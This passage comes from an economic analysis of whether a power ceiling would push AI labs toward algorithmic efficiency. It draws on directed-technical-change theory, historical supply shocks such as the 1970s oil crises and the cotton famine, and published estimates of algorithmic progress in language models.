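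Effective compute is also A × C, which looks like bad news for the idea that a ceiling encourages efficiency. But effective compute is only one ingredient of what a lab produces. Acemoglu also covers the case in which technology makes each unit of the scarce input do more work, and firms combine it with other inputs that are hard to swap for it. If doubling all the inputs doubles output, the condition for scarcity to encourage invention can be written very simply:

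Scarce input's share of total cost < 1 − σ

When σ = 0.5, scarcity directs invention toward saving an input only if that input accounts for less than half of total cost, and when σ is 1 or higher, it doesn't do so at any cost share. This is because an input that makes up a large share of cost contributes so much to output that having less of it shrinks the whole business, which reduces the reward for any improvement.

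Compute is an AI lab's largest cost. If it makes up two-thirds of the total, a shortage would encourage algorithmic progress overall only if σ between compute and everything else were below one-third. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour is about 9.5% of the cost of compute, so a shortage of it would encourage inventions that save only electricity if σ between electricity and the other inputs to compute were below about 0.9. A strict ceiling lowers that threshold because it raises the value of power far above its price. At the $1.50 a kilowatt-hour that matched the effect of rationing in the earlier example, electricity would be about two-thirds of the cost, and σ would have to be below about one-third. Chips and power are so hard to substitute for each other that the shortage would probably still encourage power-saving chips.

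Methods that replace compute with something else are more promising. Acemoglu finds that labor scarcity tends to encourage invention when new technology lets machines take over workers' tasks. In one numerical example, a minimum wage 25% above the market wage cuts employment by about half and leads firms to raise their level of automation from 0.75 to 0.80. A lab does something comparable when it pays experts to write and check training data so that a model can learn the same thing from fewer examples. This uses more of people's time and less compute, so a shortage of compute makes it more attractive. A lab might drop this kind of method if compute became cheap again.

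Acemoglu's argument also implies that an energy ceiling could leave AI ahead of where it would otherwise have been only if labs were underinvesting in technology, for instance because much of the benefit goes to others who copy it. Firms that gain the full benefit of their own technology choices have already picked the technology that gives them the most for the inputs they have. A shortage may lead them to pick another, but that cannot be an advance, because they could have chosen it before and would have done worse with it.

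AI labs probably do underinvest in this sense. Researchers change jobs and publish some of their results, so a lab that discovers a better method cannot keep all of the gain. If a ceiling made every lab put more into efficiency, they could all end up with better methods than they would have had without it. But a lab that keeps its discoveries secret gets most of the benefit, so it has little reason to underinvest in the first place.

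The same reasoning applies to a legal limit on power use. The Porter hypothesis holds that stricter environmental rules can make an industry more productive. In Acemoglu's model, a pollution tax leads firms to adopt cleaner technology, but this is certain to raise output only when there was little or no regulation to begin with. Further tightening can push firms to adopt cleaner technology past the point where it pays for itself.

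### What a ceiling changes for a lab

Acemoglu's models describe whole economies, and applying them to a single AI lab requires further assumptions. The argument below is this report's own, not a result from Acemoglu or any other source.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an invented example in which a $10 million training run produces a model that scores 40% on a coding test and a $100 million run produces one that scores 60%. If each tenfold increase adds 20 points, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by physical compute (C). That logarithm, log(A × C), equals log A + log C.

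Now suppose a new method doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points. A lab with $100 million of compute goes from 60% to 66%, and a lab limited to $10 million by a ceiling goes from 40% to 46%. The ceiling lowers the second lab's score by 20 points but doesn't change how many points the method adds, so a cap on C does not by itself make a proportional gain in A more valuable.

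In the earlier example of a 1 GW site, rationing raised the yearly value of a 10% saving from $0.74 billion to about $2 billion. That seems to conflict with this result because the example held both labs to the same size, so it captured the price effect and left out the market-size effect. A lab with unlimited power would grow, and once it reached 2.7 GW, a 10% saving would be worth at least $2 billion a year to it as well. If its power grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, as it has at the largest sites, it would get there in about fourteen months and from then on have more to gain from efficiency than the rationed lab.

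When a ceiling stops a lab from buying more compute, the lab can spend the money on research instead. Suppose a lab has $10 billion a year to spend, its compute is proportional to what it spends on compute, and its efficiency rises with the fourth root of research spending, so doubling efficiency takes sixteen times as much research spending. The lab gets the most effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) by spending $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on research. A ceiling then limits its compute spending to $4 billion. If the lab moves the other $4 billion into research, research spending triples and efficiency rises by about 32% (the fourth root of 3 is about 1.32). Effective compute falls to about 66% of what it would have been without the ceiling, compared with 50% if the lab had left the money unspent.

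The result depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed budget. If investors will pay for anything that promises a good return, the lab was already doing all the efficiency research worth doing, and the ceiling frees no money for more. Financing does not seem to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic, so this effect is probably weak today. It would matter more if money became tight while power was still limited.

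Researchers' time may matter more than money because researchers are harder to find. Under an energy ceiling, engineers who would have spent a year making a much larger cluster work reliably could study training methods instead, though most of the people who negotiate for land and turbines could not. But the ceiling may also leave researchers with less compute to test their ideas, in which case moving more people to efficiency work would achieve less.

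### Assumptions that would reverse the result

A lab has much more reason to value efficiency under a ceiling if it has a fixed target, such as a level of performance it has promised a customer or a rival's released model it has to match. If it had planned on two more years of compute growth at the recent trend, about 18 times, and got only the doubling that better chips provide, it would need algorithms nine times better than it had expected to hit the same target. If missing the target meant losing the contract, each step toward it could be worth far more than it would be to a lab that could buy the compute.

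Competition can also push labs toward efficiency, depending on which labs the ceiling covers. A lab with four times its rival's compute can ignore a method that gives a 20% improvement and still stay ahead. If a ceiling holds both labs to the same amount of compute, the lab that uses the method has the better model. But if the ceiling covers only one lab and leaves it with a ninth of the other's compute, a 20% improvement is too small to close the gap. Competition therefore strengthens the case for efficiency mainly when a ceiling limits all the serious competitors about equally. An American power shortage would not limit them equally, because Chinese labs are short of chips instead of power.

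The result also depends on how much extra capability is worth. So far, each step up in capability has counted equally. If a model's value instead rises by about 15% every time effective compute doubles, the steps get larger as models improve, so a lab with a ninth of the compute would gain about 36% less from any given improvement in efficiency. That lab would gain about 55% more if returns diminish, with every doubling closing about 13% of the remaining gap to the best model anyone could use, because its remaining gap is larger.

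Diminishing returns are plausible for a settled task such as translating business letters, where customers would hardly notice a better model. They are less plausible at the frontier, where labs are still increasing their spending severalfold each year. That would make little sense if they expected each further step to be worth much less than the last.

### How much effort is left to redirect?

Labs were already looking hard for efficiency before power became a problem. In the same essay, Amodei writes that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", methods that give the same result with less compute. Many are about 1.2 times, some are about 2 times, and very occasionally one reaches 10 times. A twofold multiplier would cut the cost of the $10 million model to $5 million.

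Amodei adds that companies put all of these savings into training better models, and typically end up spending more than before. He was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, so he had a reason to say that efficiency does not reduce the need for chips. Still, the claim fits the rapid growth in labs' spending on compute. We would also expect it from the market-size effect, since a lab that buys more compute gains more from using it well.

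A ceiling therefore adds to an already strong motive, but labs may have little spare compute with which to act on it. Final training runs take a small share of R&D compute. On Denain and Wu's figures, cancelling all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have raised the compute budget for the rest of its research by only about 11%. Taking power from customers would free much more, but the lab would lose revenue that helps pay for its research. The easiest change would be to shift experiments from new abilities to efficiency, though labs do not publish how they divide their experiments between the two.

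## What earlier supply shocks did to invention

Theory predicts which way a shortage will push inventors. Economists have studied past shortages, especially the energy crises of the 1970s, to learn how strong that push is and how soon inventors respond. Arab oil producers cut off sales to the United States in 1973, a second shock followed in 1979, and American energy prices kept rising until 1981. Energy then became cheaper, so this history also provides evidence about what people do with energy-saving inventions after a shortage ends.

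### How quickly patents followed energy prices

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies. Some supply energy, such as solar power, and others save it, such as methods for reusing waste heat from factories. Popp dated each patent by when its application was filed, because applications closely follow the research behind them. He measured each technology's share of all successful applications by Americans, so that a change in patent law affecting every field would cancel out.

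Inventors of solar technology reacted almost at once to the oil embargo of October 1973. They applied for 10 patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, according to *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), though some of that rise probably came before the embargo. Solar power adds to the energy supply rather than reducing energy use, so this part of the response is more like AI developers' orders for gas engines than a search for better algorithms.

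Across the 11 technologies, Popp estimates an elasticity of 0.354, so a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increases energy's share of patents by about 3.4%, and a doubling of prices increases it by 28%.

The full response takes years, because inventors react to the price they expect and adjust their expectations slowly. Popp models the expected price as a weighted average of past prices, in which each year counts 0.829 times as much as the following year. If energy prices double and stay there, 43% of the response occurs within three years, 61% within five and 85% within ten.

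Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, while prices were still rising. Popp argues that this happened because good ideas became harder to find. Each patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, and inventors became less likely over time to cite new energy patents, which suggests that the newer ones were less useful. In a draft of the study, Popp (1999) rejects the idea that politicians had lost interest, since the decline began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its height.

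The estimate of 0.354 depends on this account. When Popp replaced the citation data with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy patenting. If Popp is right about diminishing returns, and AI labs also find the easiest savings first, the extra effort a ceiling prompts could fade while the ceiling is still in place.

Even in the 1970s, invention was the smaller part of the response. Popp studied 13 energy-intensive industries and finds that new inventions account for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise. The rest came from firms substituting other inputs for energy, which produces no new knowledge.

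Even so, the median patent saved these industries $14.5 million of energy in the long run, against average research spending of $2.25 million per patent. Much of that benefit went to firms other than the inventor's, so inventors had probably been doing too little of this research. By Acemoglu's argument, when inventors do too little research, a shortage could leave their industry with better technology than it would otherwise have had.

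### How much of the gain in home appliances came from price

Many patents never lead to a product that anyone buys, so Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied products that were on sale. They used old Sears catalogs to collect the price, energy use and capacity of 735 room air conditioners (1958–1993), 275 central air conditioners (1967–1988) and 415 gas water heaters (1962–1993).

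They first estimated how much more it cost to make an otherwise identical appliance that used less energy. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% added 4% to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12% to that of a central one and 40% to that of a water heater. By following these trade-offs over time, they could separate three changes that make the average model more efficient. Technology can improve in general, making appliances cheaper both to make and to run. It can improve unevenly, making energy savings cheaper relative to other features. Or manufacturers can start selling efficient models they already knew how to make.

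Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall rate of improvement. They shifted air conditioner technology, but not water heater technology, toward saving energy, and they changed which models manufacturers offered. Newell and colleagues then simulated what would have happened after 1973 if energy prices had stayed at 1973 levels, and if the government had never set efficiency standards.

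| | Room air conditioners, 1973–93 | Central air conditioners, 1973–88 | Gas water heaters, 1973–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in efficiency | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to efficiency standards | 24% | not studied | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects interact. The negative figure means water heaters would have become slightly less efficient without higher prices and standards. Prices explain between a quarter and a half of the gains, and some of the price-driven gains came from existing designs. The estimates are imprecise. For room air conditioners, the estimated price effect is 8.2 percentage points with a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could plausibly be zero.

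Most of the improvement in air conditioners would have happened without any energy crisis. The same is probably true of AI, where labs were already finding compute multipliers before power became scarce. If efficiency rises quickly under a ceiling, only the part of the rise above the earlier trend is due to the ceiling.

Energy prices had more effect on appliances once buyers could see how much energy each one used. The US government made manufacturers put this on labels, starting around 1980 for room air conditioners and water heaters. Newell and colleagues could not find a reliable response to energy prices in either product before the labels, but afterwards the response was close to what they would expect from well-informed buyers. An AI lab pays for its own compute and can measure what each experiment uses, which is one reason to expect labs to respond more strongly than appliance makers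 did.

### Did saving energy slow other kinds of progress?

A rise in energy's share of patents could mean that people invented more, or that they worked on energy instead of something else. The total number of patents does not show which happened. According to Popp's draft, successful patent applications by Americans fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, then recovered to 59,032 in 1990. Energy was expensive for much of the decline, but economists disagree about whether people were inventing less or had become less willing to patent.

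Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) study the whole US economy in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*. They model output as made from two inputs, fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour. They use annual data on quantities and prices to work out how much more productive each input must have become. They find that energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly when the oil shocks hit.

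Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, repeated the exercise with quarterly data from 1949 to 2022. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs is 0.026, very close to the 0.021 that Hassler and colleagues found. With that value, their measure of energy-saving technology works out as:

Growth in energy-saving technology = growth in output − growth in energy use + 0.027 × growth in energy's share of costs

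If output grows by 3% in a year and energy use stays flat, nearly all of the 3% counts as better technology. The reasoning is that firms can hardly replace energy with anything else, so only better technology could have let them produce more with the same amount. But other ways of cutting energy use, such as closing a steelworks and importing the steel, also count as better technology in the formula. Känzig and Williamson checked whether changes in the structure of the economy or the growth of renewables could explain the pattern, and concluded that neither could.

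On this measure, energy-saving technology hardly improved between 1950 and 1970, but improved much faster afterwards. Slower progress in other technology seems to have partly offset this gain. In *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an earlier version of their study, Hassler and colleagues found that over periods of several years, technology that saved capital and labour tended to improve more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster.

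Känzig and Williamson find the same trade-off after a sudden rise in energy prices. In their model, a typical shock raises prices by almost 10%. Energy-saving technology improves after a delay, while technology that saves capital and labour falls behind and the economy shrinks. But they find only a weak link between the two kinds of technology over the whole period, so progress in one does not always come at the expense of the other.

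Price shocks account for only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Most of the rest came from advances unrelated to energy prices, which Känzig and Williamson link to government programmes such as Energy Star, an efficiency label introduced in the 1990s. They identified these advances by looking for whatever best explained the changes that prices and general technical progress did not, so the link to particular programmes is partly a guess.

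Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied patents by industry in 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, firms produced 3.4% more green inventions, almost exactly Popp's figure. The ratio of green to other inventions rose 4.8%, which implies that other inventions fell by about 1.3%. Because there are many more other inventions than green ones, the total may well have fallen.

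An energy ceiling could have the same effect inside an AI lab. Researchers who spend a year making training more efficient can't spend that year on new abilities, such as better memory or control of robots. The lab might then come out of the shortage with models that are more efficient but can do fewer things than they otherwise could.

Over several decades, redirecting invention toward saving a scarce resource can greatly limit that resource's share of costs. In a working paper, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019) projected that fossil energy's share of costs would eventually rise to a little below 10%, and calculated that it would go to 100% without energy-saving inventions. But their model gives the economy generations to adapt, and few people expect AI labs to be short of power for that long.

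### What happened when energy became cheap again

Energy-saving technology kept improving after energy prices fell. In Känzig and Williamson's data, the faster improvement that began in the 1970s has continued to the present. Some of this improvement would have happened without the price shocks. Shanker and Stern (2018) calculate that the energy needed for each unit of output has fallen by 1.2–1.5% a year over the past century in the United States and worldwide, including in periods when energy prices were flat or falling.

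People changed how they used the improvements, and cars are the clearest example. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimated how much fuel economy manufacturers gave up for extra weight and engine power, and how far technology improved those trade-offs between 1980 and 2006. If cars had kept the weight, horsepower and torque of 1980, their fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60%. It rose by only about 15%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft of the paper.

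Most of the progress went into bigger and more powerful vehicles. Their average weight increased by 26% and their horsepower by 107%, the MIT Energy Initiative reports. Average fuel economy rose from about 23 miles per gallon to 27, but it could have reached 37. Buyers also moved from cars to light trucks, such as pickups and sport utility vehicles, which grew from about 20% of sales in 1980 to more than half in 2004.

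This is close to what Amodei describes at AI companies, which put their savings into better models instead of spending less. It also resembles the jump that people fear, since engineers used better fuel technology for more performance once fuel was cheap. But the change was very slow, at about 1.8% a year for the 60% gain over 26 years and about 2.8% a year for the 107% increase in horsepower.

Knittel measured progress from 1980 onwards, so car makers were mostly putting new improvements into new models as they went along, rather than using up a stock of inventions from the 1970s. The study is good evidence that people will turn efficiency into performance when they can, but much weaker evidence about what happens to saved-up efficiency gains, because it doesn't contain any.

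Car makers and their customers could also shift back towards fuel economy. When petrol prices rose by over 70% between 2004 and 2008, the fuel economy of new cars improved by roughly 10%. AI labs are just as flexible, since they can choose with each new model whether to use a saving in compute to lower costs or raise capability.

Cheap energy can also turn inventors away from alternatives. In the late 2000s, American companies began to extract large amounts of natural gas from shale, and gas prices fell. Acemoglu, Hemous and colleagues (2019) documented a collapse in green electricity innovation during the boom. A later version of the paper, *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024), models the US electricity sector. In the model, cheap gas reduces carbon emissions at first because it replaces coal. But it also makes clean energy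 innovation less profitable, which can delay or even prevent the move away from fossil fuels, and emissions are higher in the long run.

The timing alone does not prove that cheap gas caused the collapse, because subsidies and the price of solar panels were also changing in the same years. If cheap gas was the cause, then plentiful power would similarly give AI labs less reason to look for power-saving chips and some reason to move researchers to problems that large machines can solve. Capability might rise quickly at first as labs add compute, while the efficiency work that the shortage had encouraged slows down.

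### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

The oil shocks lasted about a decade and ended gradually. The American Civil War interrupted the cotton supply more abruptly. Before the war began in 1861, Britain's cotton mills, then the largest in the world, bought most of their cotton from the American South. The war cut off much of that supply until 1865, and Southern harvests took years to recover. British manufacturers had to switch to lower-quality Indian cotton.

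Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used detailed new data on the industry and found that inventors developed technologies that made Indian cotton more useful. As these came into use, the price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton returned to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful. The greater supply would normally have lowered its relative price, but the inventions increased demand enough to cancel that effect.

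Inventors had followed the market-size effect, working on the abundant input rather than the scarce one. Hanlon's result also roughly indicates how easily mills could swap the two kinds of cotton, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, the long-run relative price of two inputs depends on their relative supply raised to the power σ − 2. A change in relative supply therefore leaves the price the same only when σ is about 2, well above the value of 1 at which the market-size effect takes over.

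For AI, the closest equivalent to Indian cotton is inferior electricity. A lab that cannot get a steady gigawatt at one site may be able to get power that stops when demand peaks, or small amounts at a dozen sites. It would have a strong reason to develop training methods that cope with interruptions and slow connections between sites. Those methods would let the lab train larger models during the shortage, but most would be of little further use once it had enough steady power in one place, so they would add little to a jump in capability.

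In the cotton case, the gains appeared during the shortage. Relative prices recovered as the new technologies became available, which means manufacturers were already using them before American cotton came back.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Popp's elasticity allows a rough estimate of how much a ceiling might redirect research. In the earlier example of a 1 GW site, rationing made a saving in compute about 2.7 times as valuable. The estimate assumes that AI researchers respond to that increase as energy inventors responded to a price rise of the same size.

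| Years under the ceiling | Part of the full response | Increase in the share of research on saving compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 16% |
| 5 | 61% | 24% |
| 10 | 85% | 35% |
| Indefinite | 100% | 42% |

If a lab spent half of its research effort on efficiency before the ceiling, it would spend 58% after three years and 71% in the very long run. The long-run figure may be too high. Energy was a tiny part of American invention in the early 1970s, and solar patents were well under 1% of the total even after their sharp rise. A field that small can grow by 42% with no noticeable loss to other research. A lab that already spent two-thirds of its effort on efficiency would have to give up nearly all its other research to increase that share by 42%.

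The time scale could instead be too long for algorithm research. Newell and colleagues assumed that prices take three years to affect appliances, because a manufacturer needs up to two years to redesign and retool for a single model and longer for a whole range. A lab can change how it trains a model without building a new factory. It may also know the date of its next power connection, whereas inventors in the 1970s had to guess how long oil would stay expensive. Algorithm research could therefore respond within months. Chipmakers are more like appliance makers, since a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

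Past supply shocks are also weaker evidence against a sudden jump than they seem, because AI labs can adopt improvements faster. Engine improvements reached the road slowly because people keep their cars for years, whereas a lab can copy new software to every machine it owns in a day. The better reason to expect a gradual release is that companies in all of these cases used their inventions as soon as doing so was profitable.

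The appliance data do contain one kind of stored gain. Manufacturers knew how to build more efficient models for some time before they sold them, and rising energy prices brought these designs to market. AI labs may have similar methods that they have not used because buying more compute was easier. A ceiling would bring those methods into use early on, and outsiders could easily mistake the result for a burst of invention. The opposite kind of stored gain, a method that works but needs more power than anyone can get, has no obvious counterpart in the oil shocks or the cotton shortage.

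Almost all of this evidence comes from changes in price, while a binding ceiling limits quantity. The American limit on sulphur dioxide, the pollutant from coal plants that causes acid rain, may be a better comparison. Until 1990, the law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the gas from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing the gas, because a plant gained nothing by going beyond 90%.

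The 1990 Clean Air Act limited total emissions instead and let companies trade permits. Inventors then patented fewer scrubber improvements, partly because many plants could comply by burning cleaner coal. But the inventions they did make raised the share of gas that scrubbers removed by 1.71% a year. In 1995, the first year of trading, companies installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95% of the gas.

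The design of an energy ceiling could matter in the same way. If a law required data centres to use an approved type of cooling, engineers would mostly look for ways to make that cooling cheaper. A cap on total power would reward every kind of saving, including better algorithms. It would also reward labs for getting around it, for example by building abroad, just as the emissions limit led some plants to switch to a different coal.

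The comparison is weakest in how the research is done. An engineer who designed a better air conditioner in 1975 used almost no electricity compared with what the design would later save. High energy prices hurt that kind of research mainly by causing recessions. AI researchers test their ideas on the same chips, and with the same electricity, that their lab needs for training models and serving customers. Popp's elasticity includes inventors' greater motivation when energy is scarce, but not the harm to their research from having less equipment.

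## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves and where the gains come from

An energy ceiling would slow AI only slightly if labs could make their methods ten times more efficient every year on the computers they already have, but it would slow AI much more if most of the measured gain comes from training ever larger models. Central estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to nearly 60-fold, and researchers disagree about where the gains come from.

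### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach it. It needs few assumptions, but only a handful of models set a record at any one level, so the estimated rate of improvement can vary greatly with the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show this for models that label photographs. The compute required to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a gain of about 2.9 times a year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of roughly 250,000 times a year.

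In the other method, researchers fit a single equation to all the models, predicting each one's performance from its compute and release date. If being a year newer helps a model as much as tripling its compute, efficiency is rising threefold a year. But compute grew steadily over the same years, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of better methods.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted such an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites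 a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study. With updated data, the upper end of the interval is 64 times a year.

### Why newer estimates are higher

Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship:

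Capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 across families of Meta's Llama models, where the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

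The result depends heavily on k, because when compute helps only a little, it takes much more compute to match a given improvement in b. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and using Llama 3.1 gives 20 times, and the confidence intervals for the three families range from 1 to 50 times. A regression on all the models at once gave 20 times a year, while tracking fixed levels of capability gave estimates from 2 to 400 times.

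*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) tracks fixed levels of capability in models from 2023 to 2025. The scores include gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver. The median efficiency gain across levels was 16 times a year and a weighted average was 57 times, with one level at about 30,000 times.

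Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, objected that the result came mainly from two models that had used compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average fell to 44 times, the median stayed at 16, and Shah conceded the point. But he still thought the figures were too high, because developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them with the tests in mind, and because many newer models reason at length before answering, which uses computing power that isn't counted in training compute. Scher's overall guess, allowing for other evidence, is 20 times a year.

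Scher measures catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to match a capability level that someone has already reached. Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower can train on the leading model's output and already knows that the goal is possible. A lab that already has the best model but can't get more electricity has neither advantage.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His review is the source of Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, which covers all stages of training. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Ho admits that he might give a different one on another day.

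| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–23 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, overall guess | Catch-up, including post-training | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgement) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

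### How differences between labs distort the estimates

The 2024 study treats all labs as equally good at any given date, but they are not. Whitfill (2025) explains the resulting bias in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Suppose a lab with excellent algorithms can lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker lab uses ten times the compute just to keep up. The larger run looks no better in the data, so compute seems to matter little. The equation then attributes most of the improvement over the years to the date, which makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too high.

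If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the estimate is too low instead. Shah said the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 were widely believed to have used compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which fits the case where the estimate is too high.

The error could be large. When researchers hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the amount of training data, the exponent for how quickly a model's error falls is about 0.37. The 2024 study estimated 0.04, about a ninth of that. Because the rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, Whitfill suggests that the study may overstate progress about ninefold. Taken literally, that would reduce 2.7 times a year to about 1.1 times. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 team attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data.

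The Rosetta Stone study avoids part of the problem by estimating k within families that share a recipe. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, addressed it by estimating each major developer's efficiency separately. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year.

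They also found large differences in efficiency between developers. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within the same company, efficiency differed about 40-fold between the most and least efficient tenths of models. A single yearly rate is therefore a crude summary, and a lab with poor methods could gain more by copying other labs than by inventing new methods.

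### How larger training runs can look like steady invention

Measured efficiency can rise every year even if nobody invents anything. Suppose an old design gains 10 points on a test each time compute rises tenfold, and a new design gains 15. Both score 30 with the compute a lab uses today. The lab switches to the new design, never improves it, and quadruples its compute each year.

| Year | Compute | Score with the new design | Compute the old design would need | Apparent gain in efficiency |
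|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 1× |
| 1 | 4 | 39 | 8 | 2× |
| 2 | 16 | 48 | 64 | 4× |
| 3 | 64 | 57 | 512 | 8× |

Efficiency doubles every year when measured against the old design. But if an energy ceiling froze the lab's compute in year 2, the efficiency gain would stay at 4 times and the score at 48, because the new design is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its advantage over the old design grows only when the lab uses more compute.

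*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something like this happened between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 study implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient over those years, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible.

They first trained a small modern language model, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers (parameters), and replaced one feature at a time with an older alternative, a method called ablation. The biggest efficiency gain, 1.87 times, came from a better way of keeping the signals inside the network at a steady size. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67 times, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44 times. The other changes gave less than 1.2 times each.

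The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since 2017 predicts a gain of 3.55 times, but making all four together gave only 1.33 times. In total, the modern model was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the leading design before researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. Published estimates for three things the team did not test brought the total to about 76 times:

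- better training data, about 3 times
- better ways of splitting text into pieces, about 1.6 times
- mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, about 2 times

That still left a gap of about 290 times.

The next experiment compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with scale. The team trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

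Prediction error − 1.9 = A × (compute)^(−α)

The 1.9 is error that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so Transformers improve faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times as much to match a stronger one. The main refinements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the exponent, which was 0.089 without them.

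Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that labs should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, an approach now called Chinchilla scaling. The older advice wasted little compute on small models but more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using published formulas, assuming that labs had followed each recipe in turn.

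They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× |
| All the scale-independent changes | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Together, these gains improve algorithmic efficiency about 2.1 times a year. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. At only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the inventions combined would have improved efficiency about 20 times, less than the estimated 32 times from better hardware over a decade.

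The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extended the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger would change the total to about 500 or 36,000 times, respectively, even with the curves fixed at their measured positions at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better than they did in these runs, because few people have tried to tune large ones. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

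Scale may matter even more than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later papers in which the method's advantage grows with compute. One reports a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Their estimates differ widely, but both papers suggest that labs would have gained less from this method without larger training runs.

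### How much of the gain comes from better data

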